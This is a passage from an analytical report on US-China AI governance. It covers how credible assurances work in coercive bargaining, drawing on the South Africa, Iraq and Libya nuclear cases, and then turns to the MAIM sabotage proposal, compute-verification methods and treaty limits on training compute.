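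Officials may also think further ahead than the public does. To approximate them, Cebul and colleagues looked separately at the 296 respondents who were over 40 and had a college degree. In this group, a record of restraint reduced willingness to resist by about 50% more than it did among all respondents, and the effect of power was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that experienced people give more weight to promises. But being over 40 with a degree does not give someone a foreign minister's experience, and the smaller group makes the estimates less precise.

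### Three ways to be punished after giving in

Pauly's evidence about real governments comes from archives, memoirs, interviews and captured recordings. Some of the states he studied had good reason to be suspicious, because a government that has already decided on war may issue demands just to make the war look justified, and no diplomatic technique can fix that. But even a sincere government may punish a state that has complied, and Pauly traces this to three causes.

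A threat can weaken the promise that goes with it when a government ties several demands to the same penalty. A state that meets one demand then still faces the penalty because of the others. The government can avoid this by giving each demand its own penalty, which it can lift separately.

A promise to spare a target that complies is also weaker when several governments, or several branches of one government, can punish the target independently. A deal with one of them may be worthless if a "spoiler" that wants more can carry out the threat alone. Negotiators can compensate spoilers, include them in the deal or exclude them from the talks.

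The last cause is the concession itself. A state that opens its files may reveal offences the threatening government didn't know about, and that government may then decide the state deserves more punishment. The remedy is for the threatening government to show how much it already knows, so that the state can confess without making its position worse.

### South Africa: two demands, one punishment

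From 1975 the United States pressed South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have opened all its nuclear sites to the IAEA. Governments around the world were also pressing it to end apartheid. In August 1977 Soviet satellite photographs exposed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. The United States and France threatened serious consequences, and American diplomats offered to show the South Africans the evidence. President Jimmy Carter cared more about stopping the test than getting a confession, and wrote to an aide that the South Africans could lie about their plans to save face. South Africa did not carry out the test.

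This early success for shared knowledge did not last. South African officials took the threats seriously, but they also concluded that the sanctions were really about apartheid and would continue whatever they did about the treaty. André Buys, who later led a working group on nuclear strategy, summed up the choice: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." South Africa went on to build six bombs.

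President Ronald Reagan tried to take apartheid out of the nuclear talks with South Africa in the 1980s. In 1986, Congress overrode his veto to pass a sanctions law that covered both issues. That year, an American envoy told South Africa's foreign minister that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform at home. Relief came only after F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, gave way on both demands. The United States lifted the law's sanctions in July 1991, the same week South Africa signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

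The case supports Pauly's account of why pressure failed, since South African leaders thought the threats were real and the sanctions were hurting. It is weaker evidence about why South Africa disarmed. Pauly accepts that the leaders did so because white rule was ending and, out of racism, they did not want to leave the bombs to a Black-majority government. Their fear of Soviet-backed forces in the region had also given them a reason to want the bomb regardless of sanctions.

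Separating the demands would also have had a drawback, because South Africa would have won some relief while apartheid continued, and Congress would not accept that. Governments often combine their demands because they care about all of them.

### Iraq: confessions that made things worse

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept sanctions on Iraq and tied their removal to the elimination of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed most of what it had not declared, along with records that could have proved it had done so. Iraqi officials told inspectors only what they believed the inspectors already knew, because they feared that any new admission would give the United States a reason to attack.

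Saddam soon doubted that concessions would help. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, he complained that he had given up the weapons and got "not even a piece of bread" in return. On the Security Council, France and Russia favoured lifting sanctions in stages as Iraq complied. The United States and Britain wanted to wait for complete disarmament, and either could block a decision.

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who knew the weapons programmes well, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors. Iraq had to assume that its secrets were out. Within two weeks it led the inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm, hoping to blame the concealment on him. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean. At the time, however, the documents convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at hiding things and made them more suspicious.

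Iraq therefore suffered for its honesty, much as its officials had feared. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Pauly found in the captured records that Saddam told his advisers Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998.

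These recordings are unusually good evidence because they show how the target reasoned. They fit the theory best between 1993 and 1998. In October 1998 the United States made Saddam's removal its official policy, and no assurance can persuade a ruler to accept a demand for his own overthrow. The theory fails in November 2002, when Iraq let inspectors back in although it had less reason than ever to expect mercy. Fear of invasion may have been enough to win that concession, but the United States still overthrew Saddam the following year.

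### Libya: a promise believed, then broken

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. According to Pauly's chronology, Muammar Qaddafi was ready to make the deal before the capture, hesitated when he saw it on television, and needed another telephone call with the other side before he went ahead. This complicates Vice President Dick Cheney's conclusion that the war had frightened Qaddafi into surrender.

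American and British negotiators had spent months making their promises easier to believe. Since 1998, UN sanctions had covered the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, while separate American sanctions covered Libya's weapons, so Libya could settle the two matters one at a time. The final talks were secret, which kept out Israeli leaders and the more hawkish American officials. The negotiators also shared intelligence from inside the black-market network that had supplied Libya, which showed Qaddafi that they would learn little from a confession. By then, Washington had dropped its aim of removing him.

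The threat still mattered. Pauly himself writes that the invasion of Iraq made Qaddafi willing to consider a gamble. Other scholars think Qaddafi gave up little of value, because his scientists could not get much of their equipment to work. If so, K in the formula would be small, and a modest assurance would have been enough. But Libya was still buying weapon designs in 2002, which would be odd if the government thought its programme was worthless.

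In 2011 Libyans rose against Qaddafi, and American and British air power helped the rebels overthrow him. Whether this broke the 2003 bargain is open to dispute. Pauly says it did, while Cebul and colleagues say only that it "arguably" did. The governments that intervened objected to Qaddafi's violence against his own people, not to the weapons deal. That distinction would do little to reassure a ruler considering a similar offer. When an American official held up Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media replied that the United States had "coaxed" Libya to disarm and "then swallowed it up by force."

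Libya's fate showed that a promise about one dispute does little to protect a state when a different dispute breaks out. It did not end such bargaining altogether, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

### What this means for a standoff over AI

An offer to trade American chip controls for limits on Chinese AI would run into all three of Pauly's problems. The controls slow dangerous AI projects, but they also protect America's economic lead and hold back China's armed forces. If China capped its training runs, Washington would still have the other reasons to keep the controls. A believable offer would have to name the chips or services China could buy and the conditions it would have to meet first. It would also have to explicitly exclude the other controls, so that China did not mistake them for a broken promise.

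Congress could undermine a settlement. In 2017, for example, it limited the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. A law that required chip controls until China complied would make the threat firmer, but if it didn't say how the controls would end, it would also make relief harder to promise. An international institution would add governments that could each hold out for more concessions.

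Fear of self-incrimination would be strongest at the first inspection, when a state might have to reveal a training run that it had denied. South Africa's experience offers a way to reduce that fear. After it joined the NPT, the IAEA concentrated on accounting for its uranium and did not press it to admit that it had built bombs. De Klerk announced the arsenal only in March 1993, after South Africa had dismantled it. An AI institution could likewise begin with the chips a state has now and ask about past runs later. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors could measure uranium, whereas a state can copy a finished model and keep it almost anywhere. An amnesty for past training runs would leave the models they produced in existence.

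Rivals could also tell the host what they already know about its sites. The host would then have less to lose by being honest, but it might learn how they found out and hide its sites better next time.

The United States and China have one advantage over the parties in Pauly's main cases, because each can hurt the other badly if the other breaks a promise. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear missiles from the island. Russian archives indicate that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was preparing to accept this even without the secret American offer to withdraw missiles from Turkey. The pledge came from a government with strong reasons to avoid war with a nuclear power. China can count on similar American caution today, but it might stop doing so if it thought the United States was about to gain a decisive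 strategic advantage.

### Threatening to sabotage dangerous projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to make AI safer through a permanent threat between states, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, states would be ready to derail any rival project aimed at superintelligence through covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, with physical attack as a last resort. MAIM's proponents argue that this would cost less and fail less often than trying to win a race.

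The proposal could lead rivals to negotiate by making a race pointless. If each government expects the others to wreck its most ambitious project, it gives up little by agreeing not to start one, so K in the formula shrinks. Deterrence could also allow more time to find technical and political solutions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might complement cooperation in this way.

The paper also raises serious doubts about the idea. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets, so the threat would probably only delay dangerous AI. As developers improve their defences, perhaps with AI systems that repair security flaws, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, which would leave states with only missiles to threaten with. A government could risk nuclear war by firing on a data centre where it wrongly believed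 a rival was training a dangerous system. The paper takes no position on whether states should pursue the idea, partly because an AI race also raises the risk of nuclear war.

The assurance dilemma suggests a further objection, which is that a state that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by opening its sites. It also takes a risk, because an inspection could show its rivals which buildings matter most and how well it protects them. Iraq faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when a list of its old weapons facilities could also have been used to choose targets for air strikes.

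It is also especially hard to make a credible promise not to carry out covert sabotage. To make the threat believable, a government needs ways into its rival's projects before any crisis begins. If the rival finds one, it will probably conclude that the attack has already started. When a training run fails at an inspected site, the host may also be unable to tell an ordinary fault from an attack, so it could lose faith in a promise that its rivals had kept.

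Supporters of MAIM have a reasonable answer, based on a distinction that Pauly takes from the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Some threats are extortion, because the threatener would have no interest in doing the harm except to get its way. Others describe an interest the threatener already has: "If you do X, I'll have no need to do Y." A government that would sabotage a project only because it feared the result would have no reason to risk sabotage once the project stopped.

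That answer works only if the saboteur can see that the project has stopped, which requires the inspections that fear of sabotage discourages. It also assumes that the saboteur wants only safety. A government that hoped to win the race would have a motive to damage its rival's permitted projects too, and Washington and Beijing have each given the other grounds to suspect this ambition. States that wanted to combine MAIM with inspections would therefore need to define narrowly which projects they would attack, and promise to leave inspected sites alone. Opening a site would then offer some protection if the host believed the promise.

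## Enhanced transparency: what a state would show, and how it could be checked

A promise to spare inspected sites means little until both sides agree on what inspectors may see there. Transparency is also the easiest concession for a state to offer, because the state can show more of its AI programme without changing it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the host state ran the computations it declared, whether those computations obeyed the rules, whether its known data centres also did something else, and whether it has data centres or scattered stocks of chips that nobody else knows about. A government that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so verification is only about as strong as the weakest of these checks.

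### Declaring chips and data centres

The host would first list its large stocks of AI chips, the buildings that hold them and the companies that own them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding the factories that make the chips.

A state's list of its large sites gives inspectors something to compare with what they find. Any large site missing from the list is a violation, whatever the host was doing there, but the list proves nothing by itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, Chinese and European rules already ask developers to report on their own systems, and that such reports do not replace outside checks.

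A rival could also use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues think states could accept this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments could exchange such lists now, without new technology, though they would first have to make companies supply the information. The United States and China have not publicly discussed anything of this kind.

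### Counting the chips

Inspectors would then visit the listed buildings, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start this immediately if the host grants access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but warns that it is labour-intensive. Inspectors would learn the host's computing capacity from the count, but very little about how the host uses it.

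Chips might eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on this method.

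Both methods track chips more than buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. New chips also depend on a few companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China would presumably want to see these companies' records too before it trusted a count of American chips.

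Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced, but that roughly a million chips could remain unaccounted for.

### Reporting large computations

To show that it has kept to a limit on training, the host would have to report the program, data, resulting model, number of chips and running time for each large computation, and a rival would want to steal nearly all of this information.

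The host can put a file on record without handing it over. It runs the file through a public formula that produces a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, and gives the inspectors only the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint, but any change to the file produces a different one, so the host cannot substitute another version later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to do this for all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A device on the connecting line would record timestamped fingerprints, and the host would later have to show that its declared work matches them.

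Inspectors also need to know that the reports leave nothing out. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours to account for over 90 days. If the reports account for 95% of them, the other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running nonstop for the whole period. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips over several months, so even a 5% gap could hide a project of the kind the rules are meant to cover.

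Power meters and other sensors could narrow the margin. Secret work would make the chips draw more power than the declared jobs need, or make those jobs look unusually slow. Nobody has shown that this works well enough. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines the narrower task of checking that a data centre is answering users' requests and not training models. It expresses confidence only in accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping chip memory every few minutes, or checking outputs extremely strictly, and reports no known prototype that meets any of these standards.

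### Checking a sample

Inspectors can check the reports by picking a piece of a declared computation at random, re-running it with the host's program and data, and seeing whether they get roughly the same result. This requires a computing cluster that both sides trust. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the host controls what information leaves the building, ideally little more than a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". The hardware firm amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes a pilot that re-runs work on a single rack of chips.

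Random checks are powerful when violations are spread among the declared computations. Suppose that 1% of these computations break the rules and that a check never fails to recognise a violation. One random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a harmless computation. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors find at least one violation with a chance of about 95%. If a share p of the computations break the rules and inspectors make n checks, the chance is

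1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The total number of computations hardly matters, so three hundred checks work about as well on a list of three million as on a list of thirty thousand. Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to the manufacture of monitoring devices: if testers examine one device in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices.

| Share of declared computations that break the rules | Chance that a check recognises a violation | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
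|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | 2,995 |
| None, because the violations are at an undeclared site | 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

A government that wanted to cheat would be more likely to carry out one forbidden training run than to break the rules in every hundredth job. If the run is one job among 10,000, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. Inspectors can improve their chances by sampling chip-hours at random instead of jobs. If the run uses 1% of the site's chip-hours, 300 checks then have a 95% chance of finding it, as in the first row, even if it is a single job.

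Checks can also raise false alarms, because the same AI computation can give slightly different results each time and inspectors have to decide how much difference to tolerate. If a check wrongly flags an honest computation 1% of the time, 300 checks will raise three false alarms on average, and an honest host has a 95% chance of setting off at least one. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous results gradually, starting with a request for clarification and moving to partial penalties only after closer investigation. They also warn that a host might invent records of work it never did that would still pass a check that re-runs only part of the work. Researchers are still developing tests for this.

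### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors have to visit sites to check that their sensors and cameras are still in place, and while there they can notice things that no record contains. The IAEA compares nuclear plants with their design documents, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. An AI institution could do the same with data centres, and could also interview staff and arrive at short notice. The most thorough audit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses would add destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, but it is not yet feasible.

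A visit is the step whose results the host can least predict. A visitor may learn how the host cools and connects its machines, who supplies them, and whether the armed forces use the same building. Hosts would therefore insist on managed access, meaning rules that let them hide secrets unrelated to compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that inspectors are less likely to come across it later.

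On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models from their outputs, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Given this fear of theft, it is hard to imagine Washington letting Chinese engineers into a leading laboratory without very tight rules.

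### Looking for undeclared sites

A host could pass all the checks described so far while leaving a data centre off its list. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail, especially as dangerous AI requires less compute. They measure a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer would see from outside |
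|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | about 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | about 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. No one had tried to disguise these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide facilities of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

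How much harm a hidden site could do depends on the limit it is evading. Four treaty proposals would forbid training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who propose the lowest limit, would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Satellites could not find a cluster that small, so their treaty has to rely on tracking the chips.

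A large site is easiest to spot while the host is building it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that this holds even on the seabed. Heat sensors would probably miss a working capsule, but installing one would require shipyards and cable-laying ships, which outsiders can track. They think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or in a building that looks like a factory.

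Such a project would still need staff, who might reveal it. Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model lists 529 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme could offer staff anonymity, rewards and regular in-person meetings with inspectors, and would need no new technology. But a government could confine a secret project to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. The number of potential informants will also shrink as AI systems take over research work.

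National intelligence agencies can search without the host state's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Their evidence is awkward to use because other governments may be unable to check it and the intelligence agencies may not want to explain how they got it.

The search would get easier with time if the institution controlled all new chips. The hidden stock could not grow, so inspectors would need to find it only once, at the start.

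### Three approaches, and how ready they are

In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what their governments could check. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in the kind of evidence a checker relies on. Oversight would then rely on people with access, such as inspectors and auditors, proof on evidence about the computation itself, such as commitments and re-run work, and infrastructure on equipment in or around the chips.

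Older surveys divide the methods differently. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the AI chips, and two use separate devices, which either tap the data passing between chips or measure things like power. The other three are whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work. Each layer could in principle answer all four of their questions, so the agreement could survive the failure of one. They group re-running work with the power sensors, but on the reading above it would count as proof, because it shows what work the chips did. The sensors show only how much work was done, so in practice a checker would need both.

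Harack and colleagues are less confident in evidence from personnel, which they consider too unreliable to support an agreement alone but useful because states could arrange it quickly. They are more confident in AI chips, some of which already offer "confidential computing". This lets one party run an agreed test on another's data without seeing the data, and they think it could allow a fast start. Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat it. They point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high security certificate. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. The doubters' case seems stronger, since the attacker would be a major power's intelligence service.

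All three surveys favor devices outside the chip for the medium term, or at least predict that they will be ready sooner than on-chip ones. Engineers can add them to existing hardware, and both sides can examine a simple device far more thoroughly than an advanced processor. Harack and colleagues think some could be ready after several months of concentrated work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that designing and testing a secure processor to sit beside each AI chip and monitor it would take less than two years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design meant to work without mutually trusted chips, by controlling how information moves between its parts.

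Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term, because they think inspectors with generous access can often make up for missing technology. That may be right technically, but it requires more access, which a suspicious state least wants to give. Shih and colleagues still call for further research and testing more than a year after these surveys appeared, so much of the five years' work apparently lies ahead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification research as particularly suitable for cooperation, so rivals could at least share this work.

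### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

States could still have reasons to refuse monitoring even if the technology improved. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring is the reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though doing so could save both sides money. A state will limit its weapons only if it can see enough of its rival's to be sure the rival is doing the same. But inspections can also reveal where the weapons are and how the rival protects them, which can help an attacker.

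On this argument, a deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating in time, but not so much that the host becomes dangerously exposed. If the least monitoring that would catch cheating in time is more than the host can safely allow, no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over the past two centuries.

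The thresholds L and H can change. Better instruments lower L, as do rules that a state can break only by doing something large and slow. H rises if the host could survive an attack even after its rival had learned a lot.

### What missile inspectors were allowed to see

The United States and the Soviet Union found a workable middle ground for some of their missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Harack and colleagues cite it as a case in which new methods of verification made a treaty possible. The total ban also helped, because finding a single missile would prove a violation and nobody had to count missiles against a limit.

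Inspectors watched crews destroy the missiles and visited former bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. The Americans could measure and partly X-ray what left the factory, but they had no right to enter it.

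New START, which took effect in 2011, dealt with the harder case of weapons that both sides would keep. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. As with the sample checks on computations, the host did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick. The host opened the top of the chosen missile but kept the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count the objects under the covers without learning anything about their design.

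Inspections stopped in March 2020, when both countries paused them because of the pandemic, and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its sites, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though he promised to respect its numerical limits. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Trump called for a new and better treaty. In their Shenzhen declaration with Xi, Putin and Trump promise only dialogue, not a right to inspect one another's warheads.

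So the limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years, and neither country is known to have exceeded them by much. This was in large part because each side could still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, as it had before inspections began. States would have much less to fall back on under an AI agreement, because a satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. If inspections lapsed, the host's rivals would soon know little about its compliance and might assume it was breaking the agreement.

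### Does AI have such a middle range?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development would be no worse than those that states managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations are substantial, since states would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and an initial verification system that they could expand quickly.

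The most optimistic argument is that computing allows a kind of verification that missiles never did. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. If the United States and China could check each other this way, inspectors would learn whether the host had complied and almost nothing else, so L would be close to zero in terms of useful secrets. Harack and colleagues agree that a perfect system of this kind would remove the trade-off, but they expect real systems to fall short.

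Even a perfect system would protect only the contents of a computation. It would not hide the building, power lines or cooling plant from a saboteur. A leak would also do more damage than it did with missiles, because counting a warhead did not give anyone a warhead, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. The monitoring devices could also be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on simple designs, keeping the devices off the internet and taking a random sample apart.

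Whether a middle range exists seems to depend on what the parties want to check. One probably exists already for the number of chips at large declared sites, because a count reveals little that satellites and sales records don't show. There is probably none today for the contents of training runs, because inspectors would have to see code and data that no leading state would show them. That won't change until someone builds outside devices and a shared cluster that both sides trust.

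Small hidden sites are the hardest case for verification. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of commercial buildings. Searching them all would require a right of entry that no major power would grant. A treaty could avoid the problem by setting limits high enough that small sites could not reach them in a reasonable time, or by controlling chips so tightly that few go missing.

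*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends starting with an incomplete system that gives inspectors the legal power to close the gaps once governments are willing. Chip counts could then begin before the rest of the system is ready. But the host would have to accept in advance that inspectors may later ask for more, and a state that already expects one demand to lead to another may see that as a reason to keep them out.

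## How an AI programme can be changed instead of stopped

Inspections can make a standoff worse if they show that a state is about to train a model far stronger than anything its rivals have. The state would then have to change its programme to end the standoff. No major power is likely to give up advanced AI altogether, so states would probably bargain over a modified programme, one that continues with its most threatening parts capped, removed or converted.

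| Change | Fear it mainly answers | Main cost to the state | How the state could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the compute used for training | Its next model will be far stronger than anyone else's | Better models, and perhaps a lead | Start a larger run |
| Ceiling on chips in one place | It will race ahead before anyone can react | Slower work, moving costs, more inspectors | Bring chips back together, or build a new site |
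| Conversion of training sites to running existing models | It will quietly resume training | Research capacity, though it keeps the income from users | Rewire the site |
| Removal of a particular ability | It will use AI for one kind of attack | The same skill for defence | Train the model on the missing material |
| Limits on kinds of research | Better methods will make the other limits useless | Scientific freedom, and progress in chips and software | Lift the ban, or work in secret |
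| An agreed ability to halt | A run will go wrong and nobody will stop it | Some control over its own systems | Restart the run, or bypass the switch |

The two sides disagree about how easy a limit should be to reverse. The state will accept a limit more readily if it can go back to its old programme when its rivals break their promises, but the rivals will offer less for a limit that the state could undo over a weekend.

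### A ceiling on training

The most detailed set of limits so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops anyone from building it.

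MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the compute limits from the November 2025 version. Developers could train models freely with up to 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to show their code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The treaty would ban anything larger, as well as further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations.

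This ceiling is so low that every leading laboratory would have to stop training new flagship models, although people could keep using existing ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

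MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need either, so the drafters chose a number well below the current frontier and call it a gamble. They also expected one or two years to pass before any treaty took effect, during which better methods would make a run of 10²⁴ operations more powerful.

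Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. A government that agrees about the danger may accept them too, but one that mainly fears cyberattacks or falling behind would not, and might agree only to a ceiling of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. A high ceiling is also easier to enforce because larger runs are harder to hide, but a state that can legally keep 100,000 chips running is much closer to breaking the limit.

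### How much warning the rivals would get

Simple arithmetic shows how close. If a state decides to break the ceiling, the forbidden run will take

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

Suppose the forbidden run needs 10²⁶ operations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's advertised speed with 16-bit numbers. Chips run below their advertised speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The run would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, with 100,000 chips, and about 290 days with 10,000. If better algorithms let developers reach the same result with a third of the operations, 10,000 chips would need only about 96 days.

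These figures now understate chip speeds. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the H100's speed. Scher and colleagues assume that half of this speed is useful, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's later B200 chip is more than twice as fast. The largest sites have also grown. At about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, a one-gigawatt site could run the equivalent of a million H100s.

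| Hardware | Useful operations per second per chip | Time for 10²⁶ operations | With algorithms 3 times as efficient | With algorithms 20 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 290 days | 96 days | 14 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 29 days | 10 days | 35 hours |
| 10,000 H100s, 8-bit | 10¹⁵ | 116 days | 39 days | 6 days |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 10¹⁵ | 12 days | 4 days | 14 hours |
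| 100,000 B200s, 8-bit | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 5 days | 41 hours | 6 hours |
| One-gigawatt site (a million H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁵ | 28 hours | 9 hours | 83 minutes |

The draft treaty gives an accused government five days to answer an inquiry. With 100,000 H100s, that would take up almost half the warning time. At a one-gigawatt site, the training run would finish before the answer was due.

The real margin could be longer, because large runs often fail and restart, and a finished model still needs testing and further training before it is much use to an army. It could also be shorter, because the table assumes that the rivals notice the breach on the first day.

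A ceiling on training gives rivals little warning if the state keeps a huge site ready. Limiting the chips helps more, because a state with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long to do the same training. If it first has to build a new site, the construction time adds to the warning. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at twelve months.

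### Where to put the chips

Negotiators could limit how many chips a state may keep at any one site. This would spread the state's chips out and make a large training run slower and more awkward. But inspectors would have more sites to visit, and a developer could still spread one run over several of them.

Scher and colleagues would instead have each state consolidate its chips within 120 days, putting every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. A university laboratory with a cluster slightly over the limit might have to send its chips to a data centre and use them remotely. States would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

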